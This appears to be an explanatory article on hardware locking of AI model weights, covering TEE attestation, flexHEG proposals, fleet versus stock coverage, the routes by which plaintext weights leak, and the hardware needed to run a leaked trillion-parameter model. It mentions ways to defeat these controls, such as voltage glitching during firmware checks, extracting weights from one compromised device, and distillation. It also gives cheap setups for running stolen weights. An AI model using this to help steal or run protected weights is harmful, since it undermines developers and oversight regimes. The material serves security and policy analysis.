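# Chips that do not enforce hardware locks on AI model weights

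## What does it mean to lock a model's weights to hardware?

The owner of an AI model can protect it with hardware locking, which means keeping the model's weights encrypted and giving the decryption key only to chips that enforce agreed rules. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model, whatever its developer intended.

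Companies mostly run large models on accelerators, which are processors built to do the many multiplications and additions a neural network needs. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar, but Google, Amazon and several Chinese firms design others. An ordinary central processor (CPU) can do the same arithmetic more slowly. Nothing in the arithmetic ties a set of weights to one chip, so a lock has to add that tie, and it can do so only on chips with the right security hardware. Many processors lack this hardware or run with it turned off. A non-participating accelerator is any processor, including a CPU, that can run a model but does not enforce the scheme's rules.

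Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key, a short secret number, can recover it. Files are routinely encrypted on disks and while crossing networks, but ordinary processors compute on readable numbers, so the weights must be decrypted into plaintext before the model can run. Locking schemes do this inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a TEE as hardware built into a processor to shield a running program from everything else on the same machine. It is meant to keep out the operating system, the data centre's administrators and, ideally, the machine's owner. Running programs in a TEE is known in the industry as confidential computing.

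### A locked session, step by step

The commercial version of the idea is for model companies whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. In NVIDIA's reference architecture for such deployments, the weights reach the customer fully encrypted and the customer never sees them. The developer never sees the customer's prompts. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the procedure into twelve steps, summarized below.

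Before anything runs, the developer signs the software that will operate the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating the conditions for releasing the decryption key. The parties also register reference values, or fingerprints of the approved software, firmware and chip settings. The customer's machine then starts a protected virtual machine, and the hardware takes a fingerprint of each component as it loads. Cohere, a model company, offers a similar service in which the fingerprints cover the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the configuration, the workload and the state of the GPU.

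Software inside the protected area now requests the key from a key server. The server replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The machine signs its measurements together with the nonce, using secret keys built into the CPU and GPU, and sends back the signed statement, called an attestation. Without the nonce, an attacker could record one valid attestation and replay it from a different machine.

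The server compares the attestation with the reference values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, revoked certificates and chips with disabled security features. If everything matches, the server sends the key over a secure channel into the protected area, and the secrecy of the weights then depends on the chip. Software in that area decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model starts taking requests.

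It also depends on whoever runs the key server, because they decide which machines are approved. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* therefore says that the firm supplying the confidential-computing software should not hold the model keys unless it openly operates the key-release service, and that developers building applications on the model should hold neither the keys nor the plaintext weights. The procedure also has a narrow scope. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers only the secrecy of the model while it is answering requests, and gives insecure backups of the weights as an example of something it does not cover.

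### What a chip needs to take part

The session above requires several things of the chip, the first being a unique secret key that nobody can extract. If an owner could extract the key, they could use a laptop to sign attestations as if it were a data-centre GPU, and the key server could not detect the substitution.

The chip also needs a verified start-up. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe its two usual parts. Secure boot lets the chip run only firmware carrying the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection lets it accept only firmware with a version number higher than one stored in its secure memory, so an owner cannot reinstall an old version with a known hole. Neither is absolute. A common attack replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the instant the chip checks the signature, which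 can make an unprotected chip accept the replacement.

Attestation depends on both of these, since a signed measurement is weak evidence if the owner can steal the signing key or alter the firmware that takes the measurement.

Data also needs protection in transit. Weights travel between a processor and its memory, and a large model occupies many chips that exchange data constantly, so anyone who can tap an unencrypted link can copy what passes over it. Encrypting the links takes computing power, though apparently not much. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates the amount for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU whose links to other GPUs carry about 900 billion bytes a second. At some 60 operations per byte, encryption would take 5.4 × 10¹³ operations a second, or about 3% of the chip's 1.98 × 10¹⁵. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted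 AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* currently gives a figure of the same order for the whole package, with protected performance at 98% of unprotected performance.

Resistance to physical tampering is the hardest item. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which leave marks that an inspector can find later, from tamper-responsive ones, which wipe the keys or permanently disable the chip before the attacker gets anything. Tamper-evident enclosures are enough where inspectors visit and late discovery does little harm, but finding a broken seal a month later does not bring back stolen weights. IBM sells a tamper-responsive enclosure for small cryptographic processors, but a GPU gives off far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated in 2024 that two centimetres of copper between a 700-watt chip and its cooling would leave the chip about 42 °C hotter than the outside surface.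 They thought this problem could be solved but were unsure whether even the best enclosures would stop a state.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found many of the necessary features already in use on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. It also found that the commercial versions generally do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add that protection. This is a serious problem for hardware locking because a customer who owns the machine has physical access to it.

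### Able, switched on and trusted

A chip with the features is an enforcing chip only if three conditions all hold. People discussing "secure chips" often have only one of them in mind.

A chip can enforce a lock on model weights only if its design supports it. In 2020, almost no accelerators could do this. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that secure enclaves, also called TEEs, were available only on general-purpose hardware, and urged industry and academia to develop equivalents for AI chips. NVIDIA introduced secure enclaves to its AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

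Someone must also configure the chip to enforce the lock. On NVIDIA's GPUs, confidential computing is a mode that the operator turns on, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the switch as seamless for existing applications. With the mode off, an H100 runs plaintext weights like any other GPU. The number of chips that enforce locks is therefore at most the number capable of it, and possibly much lower.

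Finally, the parties who rely on the lock must trust the chip's manufacturer. An attestation is signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so it can't reassure a verifier who suspects the manufacturer of keeping copies or leaving a deliberate flaw. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that they must also trust the cloud company hosting the machine, because it guards the hardware against physical attack. Outsiders can check little of this themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* criticizes the complexity and secrecy of the underlying proprietary systems, and Petrie and Aarne call instead for designs that third parties can verify. The same chip can therefore count as enforcing the lock for a government that trusts the manufacturer but not for a rival that doesn't, and the chip's owner can't fix this by changing a setting.

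### Encryption and refusal rules

"Hardware locking" can mean two different things. The first is the scheme described so far, which encrypts the weights so that only chips with a key can use them. Chips without the key don't need any special features for this to work. A gaming card can't read the encrypted weights, so it doesn't matter how many such cards exist. The protection lasts as long as no plaintext copy leaks.

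The other relies on refusal rules, which stop a chip from doing unlicensed work even when the weights are in plaintext. Under the operating licence in the CNAS report, for example, a security module on the chip requires a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and blocks the chip if the licence lapses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version called offline licensing and lists robust protection against tampering among the open problems. A rule can also depend on the model itself. In the 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues, a chip would run a model above a certain size only with a signed record showing that the model had passed certain safety tests.

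A refusal rule works only on chips that contain it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledged this when considering how large a cluster to exempt from the rules. They saw relatively little purpose in forbidding clusters below a given size on chips that obey the rules if there were already so many "non-guaranteeable" chips that nobody could stop people from building a cluster of that size with them.

Refusal rules also need a technical difference that the chip can detect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model searching software for vulnerabilities, where the computation is the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. A chip can check for a licence or a test record far more easily than it can judge a user's purpose.

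### The flexHEG proposal and the state of things in late 2026

The best-known plan to combine encryption with refusal rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which originated with the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second, auditable processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. That processor could encrypt outgoing data, sign statements about the work done, and block work that breaks the rules. Several parties, such as a group of states, would have to approve any change to those rules.

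*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, lists what the design might allow, including a requirement to encrypt weights so that they work only on other flexHEG-capable devices, or only on specific ones. The whole list is conditional on putting the mechanism in "all high-performance AI accelerators". Some entries do need that, such as a cap on the size of training runs, which achieves little if a developer can train on other chips. Encrypted weights do not need it in the same way, since a chip without the key cannot read them, however many such chips there are. The memo does not distinguish between these cases, and later discussion often has not either.

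By 2025 the proposal had become more modest. The original vision was for chips to enforce an agreed rulebook without inspections or registries. In an overview that year, Petrie and colleagues judged key aspects of this vision probably infeasible for early versions, for both technical and political reasons. They kept the idea that models trained on flexHEG devices might never leave the flexHEG ecosystem, but acknowledged that motivated actors would always find some computing power outside it.

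Encrypted delivery is now available as a product. NVIDIA and Cohere both document working services, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the company's three latest chip families. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing into production, but that the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial. Chips from different makers still have no common attestation standard. The experts consulted for the paper ranked a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among the field's priorities, and such a module still has to be designed and built.

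Model size also limits protection by TEE. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers it viable now for smaller models, but frontier-scale models need the GPU to come fully inside the trusted boundary. New variants keep appearing. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (August 2026) proposed licensing weights to a single device so that nobody could move them to another. It presented the idea as novel, although the flexHEG memo had suggested something very similar two years earlier.

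Refusal rules are much further off. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms and placed enforcement embedded in hardware among the least mature. The hope expressed in the flexHEG memo was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In 2024, developers were working on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but they did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Even a finished design would spread slowly. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to the leading accelerators and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts.

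### Fleet coverage and stock coverage

The number of chips a scheme has to reach depends on whether it uses encryption or refusal rules, and there are two separate quantities to measure.

Fleet coverage is the share of the chips a custodian uses to run the model that enforce the lock. The custodian is whoever is responsible for the weights, usually the developer. If a developer serves a model on 10,000 chips and 9,500 of them enforce the lock, fleet coverage is 95%. The other 500 cannot pass attestation, so the developer must either do without them or give them the weights in plaintext. If it gives them the weights, a thief has 500 chips to target, so 95% coverage is far from 95% protection. Frontier developers normally have mixed fleets. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, each with its own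 security design, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in.

Stock coverage is the share of the world's usable AI compute that enforces refusal rules or is monitored in some other way. Because chips differ in computing power, compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would provide the same peak 8-bit operations per second. If the world had 10 million H100e, with refusal rules on 4 million and inspectors watching another 1 million, stock coverage would be 50%. Someone with an unencrypted copy of the weights could run the model on any of the remaining 5 million H100e they could access.

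A developer can raise fleet coverage to 100% through its own purchasing, even when stock coverage is close to zero. Raising stock coverage requires cooperation from chipmakers, governments and chip owners who may never have heard of the model.

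## When can a chip outside the scheme run locked weights?

A non-participating chip that holds only the encrypted weights cannot run the model. The encrypted file is not hard to get, since the developer has to send it to customers and store it on ordinary disks. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design for protecting models on small devices. The design assumes that an adversary can easily obtain the encrypted model, and relies on keeping the key inside the protected part of the processor. The encryption also detects changes to the file. Without this check, an attacker might flip bits, watch how the model's answers change, and work out the weights that way.

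Unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher, even a huge data centre full of non-participating chips cannot unlock the model by trying every key. A common key length is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. If ten million H100s each performed 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and could test one key per operation, trying every key would still take about 540 million years.

Chips that don't enforce the lock start to matter once unencrypted weights exist outside it. According to RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, a thief would then need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and noted that a thief might infer it from the weights anyway.

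### How plaintext gets out

The most obvious way for a chip outside the scheme to run locked weights is for an attacker to compromise one enforcing device and extract them. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if compromised. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, study drones, sensors and other edge devices that run models locally. They point out that once one device is compromised, its TEE does nothing to protect the rest of the fleet. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) describes the same problem in apps that put identical models on many users' devices. Edge devices are much easier to capture than a server in a guarded building, so these papers provide little evidence of how often data-centre chips would be compromised. But wherever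 many machines hold the same weights, a breach of one exposes the weights used by all. The operator can revoke the compromised device's credentials and cut it off from future keys and updates, but as Oesch and colleagues note, this cannot recall weights the attacker has already extracted.

A plaintext copy may also predate the lock. Developers save intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Gekker and colleagues report that work on confidential computing has focused on inference, which means running a finished model, although checkpoints can represent months of computing. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), protected areas could in principle cover every stage from the start of training to inference, but inference is easier to cover. If a developer encrypts only the finished model, its earlier checkpoints,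 test copies and backups remain readable.

Sometimes the rules let the custodian run the model on chips that do not enforce the lock, perhaps because it does not have enough chips that do. Nobody has to break anything, because the plaintext weights are already in the memory of ordinary chips. Some technical designs also expose the weights to ordinary chips, but less visibly. Oesch and colleagues discuss Slalom, a research system that keeps the TEE small and sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator. Slalom can check the accelerator's arithmetic and hide the user's inputs from it, but the accelerator still has access to the weights.

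Finally, a party that controls the keys can defect. The custodian might copy the weights, or approve a machine that it should have refused. According to Gekker and colleagues, key management in TEE-based systems defaults to the hardware vendor, so the vendor could defect too. In their main scenario, Oesch and colleagues assume that the model's owner is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a company guarding its own property, but much less so for an international agreement, where the government hosting the data centre may want an unlocked copy. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who break them openly. They suggest that an overt state adversary might assign thousands of technical experts to find flaws.

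RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counted one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best available, and possibly a second.

### Models that nobody ever locked

Someone with enough chips can avoid the lock by training a model outside the scheme. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG report series, describes two ways to get the chips. A group could secretly manufacture powerful chips without the enforcement mechanism, or stockpile legal ones that lack it. They add that this matters only for aims such as enforcing rules on AI development worldwide, so a developer that just wants to keep its own weights secret can ignore it.

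Distillation is a less obvious case. An attacker sends a locked model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. The original weights never leave the protected hardware, so the lock has worked as designed, but the attacker gets an imitation that can run on any suitable chip. Gekker and colleagues describe this as an open problem for many uses of AI, even with a purpose-built secure module for the weights.

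### One device or a million

The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the goal. Aarne and Petrie expect that evading rules on AI development would take many. Even a few would be enough to violate rules on deployment or fine-tuning, though larger-scale violations would take more. Extracting a powerful model from the flexHEG ecosystem "may only require compromising one device". Petrie and Aarne estimate that evading licensing restrictions might take thousands or millions.

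Training pools many chips, so if a training run needs 10,000 of them, an attacker who frees one chip from its rules has only a ten-thousandth of what the run requires. But extracting a model's weights needs to succeed only once, because the result is a file that anyone can easily copy.

Aarne and Petrie's "may" matters because a large model is spread over many chips, and each holds only part of it in memory. One device is enough if the key it receives opens the complete file, or if the attacker can collect the parts over time. If a scheme gave each chip a key only to its own part, the attacker might have to compromise every chip in a group that holds one copy, which is still far fewer chips than a large training run would take.

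The asymmetry also weakens inspections. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand newly made devices, chosen at random. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a single compromised device, it would be 0.1%. Devices already in use pose a similar problem. Petrie and Aarne observe that a company that tampers with only a few could plausibly report them as lost.

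After one leak, any outside chip with enough memory could run the model, including chips sold years before the model existed. Aarne and Petrie's argument for exempting consumer GPUs depends on preventing such a leak. They accept that malicious actors could use these cards for fine-tuning and inference, but think the threat would probably be small because such actors would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models if flexHEGs protect them. The argument is fair as long as that protection holds. If it fails, the exemption will be hard to reverse, since Aarne and Petrie expect that recalling consumer GPUs already in circulation would be impractical.

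### The chance of a violation

For a leaked model, these conditions form a chain:

P(violation) = P(escape) × P(compute | escape) × P(undetected | escape and compute)

The vertical bar means "given". P(escape) is the chance that plaintext gets out. P(compute | escape) is the chance that whoever holds it has enough outside compute, meaning chips that don't enforce refusal rules and aren't monitored. The last term is the chance that their use of the model goes undetected, given both escape and compute.

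The three are probably not independent, and the formula does not assume that they are. An attacker who can defeat a well-protected chip is likely to be a state or a rich organization, which probably also has a data centre. If the thief posts the weights online, anyone who downloads them becomes a holder, and at least one holder will almost certainly have enough compute.

Detection depends heavily on scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance, ranging from security features on chips to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. It covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) excludes consumer GPUs and CPUs, and leaves the question of whether those chips can produce violations at all to further research.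 Someone quietly running a stolen model on a few machines could therefore fall outside both plans. Detecting an overt adversary helps only if other parties can respond.

Invented numbers help to show what coverage changes. Take again a custodian whose lock covers 9,500 of its 10,000 chips. Suppose that in a given year each enforcing chip has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the plaintext, that each of the other 500 has a one-in-10,000 chance, and that the losses are independent. The chance of at least one escape is

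1 − 0.999999⁹⁵⁰⁰ × 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5.8%.

The 500 exempt chips make up 5% of the fleet but account for more than 80% of the risk. If the custodian replaces them with enforcing chips, the chance of escape falls to 1.0%. The table uses these two results to calculate the rest of the chain. Its other inputs are also invented.

| Illustrative case | Escape | Enough outside compute | Undetected | Violation |
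|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale use, 95% fleet coverage, no stock coverage | 5.8% | 95% | 80% | 4.4% |
| Small-scale use, 100% fleet coverage, no stock coverage | 1.0% | 95% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Small-scale use, 95% fleet coverage, 90% stock coverage | 5.8% | 90% | 80% | 4.2% |
| Mass use, 95% fleet coverage, no stock coverage | 5.8% | 40% | 30% | 0.7% |
| Mass use, 95% fleet coverage, 90% stock coverage | 5.8% | 5% | 30% | 0.09% |

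Fleet coverage affects the chance of escape, and stock coverage affects the chance that the holder has enough outside compute. In this example, covering 90% of the world's stock cuts the risk of mass use to an eighth but hardly changes the risk of small-scale use, because the remaining tenth still contains plenty of chips for one person with one copy. Stock coverage might also make detection somewhat easier, which the table does not include. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie say that stockpiling consumer GPUs becomes more obvious as one buyer acquires a larger share of them.

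A model trained outside the scheme was never locked, so the first term is 1 and fleet coverage has no effect. The compute term then covers the chips needed to train the model as well as those needed to run it.

### Why fleet coverage must be total

The calculation above overstates the benefit of partial coverage because it treats leaks as random accidents, whereas a thief chooses which chip to attack. If an exempt chip is much easier to break into than an enforcing one, a single exempt chip may be nearly as useful to the thief as 500 of them, and raising coverage from 95% to 99.99% could achieve very little. Every exempt chip that runs the model handles plaintext, so the custodian cannot rely on the lock until no exempt chips run the model.

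The count has to include every processor that handles readable weights, including those in machines used for training, fine-tuning and testing. Oesch and colleagues warn that measuring only the CPU gives no information about the accelerator attached to it, so a server could pass a CPU-only attestation check and then send unencrypted weights to an unprotected GPU.

Even with total coverage, the weights could still escape. Chips of the same design usually run the same firmware, so a flaw in one may be present in all 10,000. Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device its own credentials and preventing any single device from signing software releases for the fleet. These measures limit the damage from a stolen credential, but they don't recover a model once it has been taken.

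Stock coverage has no comparable fixed target, because the share of chips that must be covered depends on the aim. A developer that only wants to keep its weights secret, and trusts its lock, needs no stock coverage. If the aim is to stop a large training run or a mass-market service based on stolen weights, some chips can remain uncovered, as long as nobody can gather enough of them. Stopping every use of a leaked model would require covering almost every chip able to run it.

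*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how to oversee everything a particular model does, the hardest version of this problem. Overseers would have to know about every running copy and apply the agreed oversight to it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that restricting nearly all AI chips could build confidence but is unlikely to provide strong guarantees, because covering them all is so difficult. If the model can run on consumer hardware, they think controlling all of that hardware is probably infeasible. They also doubt that the chips trusted to decrypt weights are secure enough. They find it most promising to keep the weights in a few closely monitored locations, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own insiders, and warn that this "may be the only chance to monitor inference".

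## How much hardware does it take to run a leaked model?

Someone with the plaintext weights needs a machine that can hold them in memory and read them fast enough to generate answers at a useful speed. Both requirements can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K2 and its successors K2.5 and K2.6, so many people have measured how these models run on different machines. Each has one trillion parameters, or individual weights, and uses 32 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Developers of closed frontier models mostly do not publish their models' sizes, so outsiders cannot calculate how much hardware a leaked copy would need. But a trillion parameters is enough for a very capable model. *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, a benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis using tests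 from May 2026, lists K2.6 as scoring 58.6% on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 57.7%.

### Fitting the weights into memory

The memory a model needs is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory.

At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for large models, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB. Few machines have that much, so people often quantize the weights, which means rounding each one so that it fits in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software also stores a scale factor for each small block of weights, which keeps the rounding errors down. At 4 bits the example needs

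10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 GB.

A server with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the weights fit with 140 GB to spare. The A100 came out in 2020, before NVIDIA's AI chips had secure enclaves.

Most of the spare memory goes to the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that the model does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. Hardware Corner, a hardware review site, reported that memory use for a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, peaked at 466 GB with 16,000 tokens of text. The formula gives only 336 GB for the weights.

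Part of that gap comes from the weights themselves, because "4-bit" files usually average more than 4 bits per weight. They include scale factors and often keep sensitive layers at higher precision. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, needed 404 GB for a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, a model of the same size. Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2, takes more than 600 GB, according to Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (2025). Eight A100s could hold it, but with less than 40 GB left over they could serve only a few users or fairly short conversations. DeepSeek-R1 leaves more room. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1-AWQ*, the download page for a 4-bit version, eight 80 GB GPUs can run that version at the full conversation length. SGLang's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program,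 lists eight A100s for 4-bit weights and sixteen for 8-bit.

Quantization can make a model worse, and Wang and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of running large models locally. The size of the loss depends on the model. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking to tolerate 4-bit weights, and vLLM's *Kimi K2 Think* describes the resulting speed-up as lossless. If the developer had not trained the model this way, a thief who quantized stolen 16-bit weights would probably lose some quality, but could avoid the loss by using a machine with more memory.

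The model's weights can be stored in the memory attached to a server's CPUs instead of on GPUs, and an ordinary server can hold a terabyte or more of this memory. Wang and colleagues put its price at about $3 per GB, compared with $30 for the fast memory in data-centre GPUs. At those prices, 500 GB costs $1,500 in a CPU server and $15,000 in GPUs, not counting the processors.

### How fast one user can get answers

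CPU memory is cheaper because it is slower. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every weight that the token uses. With a single user there is little arithmetic to do per weight, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. This gives an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

Kimi K2, like most of the largest open-weight models, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its trillion parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 384 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Together with the parts that every token uses, this comes to 32 billion parameters, or 16 GB at 4 bits. A CPU server with 500 GB/s of memory bandwidth could therefore produce at most 500 ÷ 16, or about 31, tokens a second. If the model used all its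 parameters for every token, the limit would be one token a second.

The machine still has to store all 384 experts, since the next token may need different ones. A mixture-of-experts design therefore reduces the bandwidth needed, by about thirtyfold in this case, but not the memory. That suits CPU servers well, because they have plenty of memory but not much bandwidth.

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs and raises its maximum speed. At 8 bits per weight, the example model would need 1,000 GB and could generate at most about 16 tokens a second on the same server. Wang and colleagues put the minimum that cloud services normally aim for at 20 tokens a second.

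### Why real speeds differ from the ceiling

Programs rarely use all of a machine's memory bandwidth. Wang and colleagues calculated that KTransformers, an open-source program for running large models on small machines, used about 221 GB/s on a server with roughly twice that. Servers with two CPUs are especially prone to this because each CPU reads its own memory much faster than the other's. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, measured 220 GB/s when a CPU read its own memory and 125 GB/s when it read the other's. With an earlier program, using both CPUs instead of one cut the time to compute a layer by only 16%.

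Coordinating the CPU and GPU also takes time. Chen and colleagues found that one program sent the GPU more than 7,000 separate instructions for each token, and that the overhead of launching them took up 73% of the GPU's time. Even after they fixed this, the CPU and GPU spent much of their time waiting for each other.

The gap is wider on GPU servers. The H200 is an NVIDIA GPU with more and faster memory than the H100. Eight of them have a combined bandwidth of 38,400 GB/s, which would allow 2,400 tokens a second for the example. SemiAnalysis measured 91 tokens a second for each of four simultaneous users. Sharing the bandwidth among four users explains at most a factor of four. The GPUs also have to exchange results many times for every token, because each one holds a slice of every layer.

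Speculative decoding can also beat the ceiling. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The formula still limits how often a machine can read the weights, but each reading can yield several tokens. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens a second for one user of Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer and larger model, and 370 with this technique.

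The formula leaves out the time a model needs to read the prompt before it writes anything. The model can process many prompt tokens together, so reading speed is limited by arithmetic, and each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter. CPUs and desktops are weak at this. Using a different program, Hardware Corner gave DeepSeek-V3 a prompt of 8,001 tokens on a Mac Studio, an Apple desktop. The machine took almost 15 minutes to read the prompt and then wrote 6.2 tokens a second. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives the Mac's arithmetic speed as 26 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the hardware could in theory have read the prompt in about 23 seconds, which means most of the delay came from the software.

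### Measured speeds on small machines

KTransformers made it much more practical to run very large models on one small server. It puts the parts of the model that every token uses on the GPU and leaves the other experts in main memory, where the CPU runs them. For DeepSeek-V3, Chen and colleagues put 17 billion parameters on the GPU and 654 billion in main memory. Sending experts to the GPU as needed would be much slower for a single user, because the link from main memory to the GPU carried only 32 GB/s. Moving the example's 16 GB across it would take half a second per token.

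Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits on a server with two Intel Xeon CPUs and one 40 GB A100, and reached 5.87 tokens a second. Letting the CPU finish some experts' work while the GPU started on the next layer raised the speed by a third and lowered accuracy by no more than 0.5% on average. Wang and colleagues report that KTransformers' published speed on the 4-bit version is about 16 tokens a second.

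The GPU can be a gaming card. TechNode (2025), a news site covering Chinese technology, reported that the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models ran at up to 14 tokens a second with a single 24 GB RTX 4090D. The KTransformers developers' announcement, *GPT-4/o1-level Local VSCode Copilot on a Desktop with only 24GB VRAM* (2025), lists 14 GB of GPU memory and 382 GB of main memory as the requirements for the 4-bit version.

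Wang and colleagues got the best results for one user of a CPU server. Their machine had two AMD server CPUs, with a nominal 1,228 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. It ran DeepSeek-R1 at 21.5 tokens a second at its original 8-bit precision and 28 at 4 bits, and Kimi K2 at 22.4. They expect speed to fall roughly in proportion to bandwidth on cheaper CPUs, which would give about 11 tokens a second for 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 on a 500 GB/s server. That may be pessimistic, since KTransformers reached 16 tokens a second with less bandwidth.

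A CPU can also run a model without a GPU, but considerably more slowly. SGLang's guide lists one model of Intel server CPU, the Xeon 6980P, as suitable for DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits. With a GPU to help, the CPU has to read only about 20 of DeepSeek's 37 billion active parameters for each token, so removing the GPU cuts the maximum speed that memory bandwidth allows by almost half. Prompt processing slows down even more. In tests by Wang and colleagues, every CPU-only setup took more than 30 seconds to begin answering once prompts were somewhat longer than 4,000 tokens, while one gaming card could process 32,000 tokens in that time.

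Desktops with a large memory shared between CPU and GPU are the simplest option. Hardware Corner reported that a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory ran 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 at just over 20 tokens a second on short prompts. Geerling linked four Mac Studios with a total of 1.5 TB of memory and got about 30 tokens a second from Kimi K2 Thinking. Apple had lent him the machines, which cost just under $40,000, and he found the clustering software fast but unstable. Apple's *Mac Studio* page now lists up to 512 GB with the newer M5 Ultra.

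| Model | Precision | Hardware | Tokens per second, one user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 16-bit | Two Xeon CPUs, one A100 (40 GB) | 5.9, or about 7.8 with overlapped experts | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 4-bit | Two Xeon CPUs, one GPU | About 16 | Wang and colleagues, citing KTransformers |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 4-bit | CPU server, one RTX 4090D (24 GB) | Up to 14 | TechNode |
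| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 8-bit | Two AMD EPYC CPUs, RTX 5090 cards | 21.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 4-bit | Two AMD EPYC CPUs, RTX 5090 cards | 28 | Wang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2, 1T | 8-bit | Two AMD EPYC CPUs, RTX 5090 cards | 22.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 4-bit | One Mac Studio M3 Ultra (512 GB) | Over 20, or 6.2 after a long prompt with other software | Hardware Corner |
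| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1T | 4-bit | Four Mac Studios (1.5 TB in total) | About 30 | Geerling |
| Kimi K3, 2.8T | 4-bit | 16 NVIDIA GPUs | 118, or 370 with speculative decoding | vLLM |

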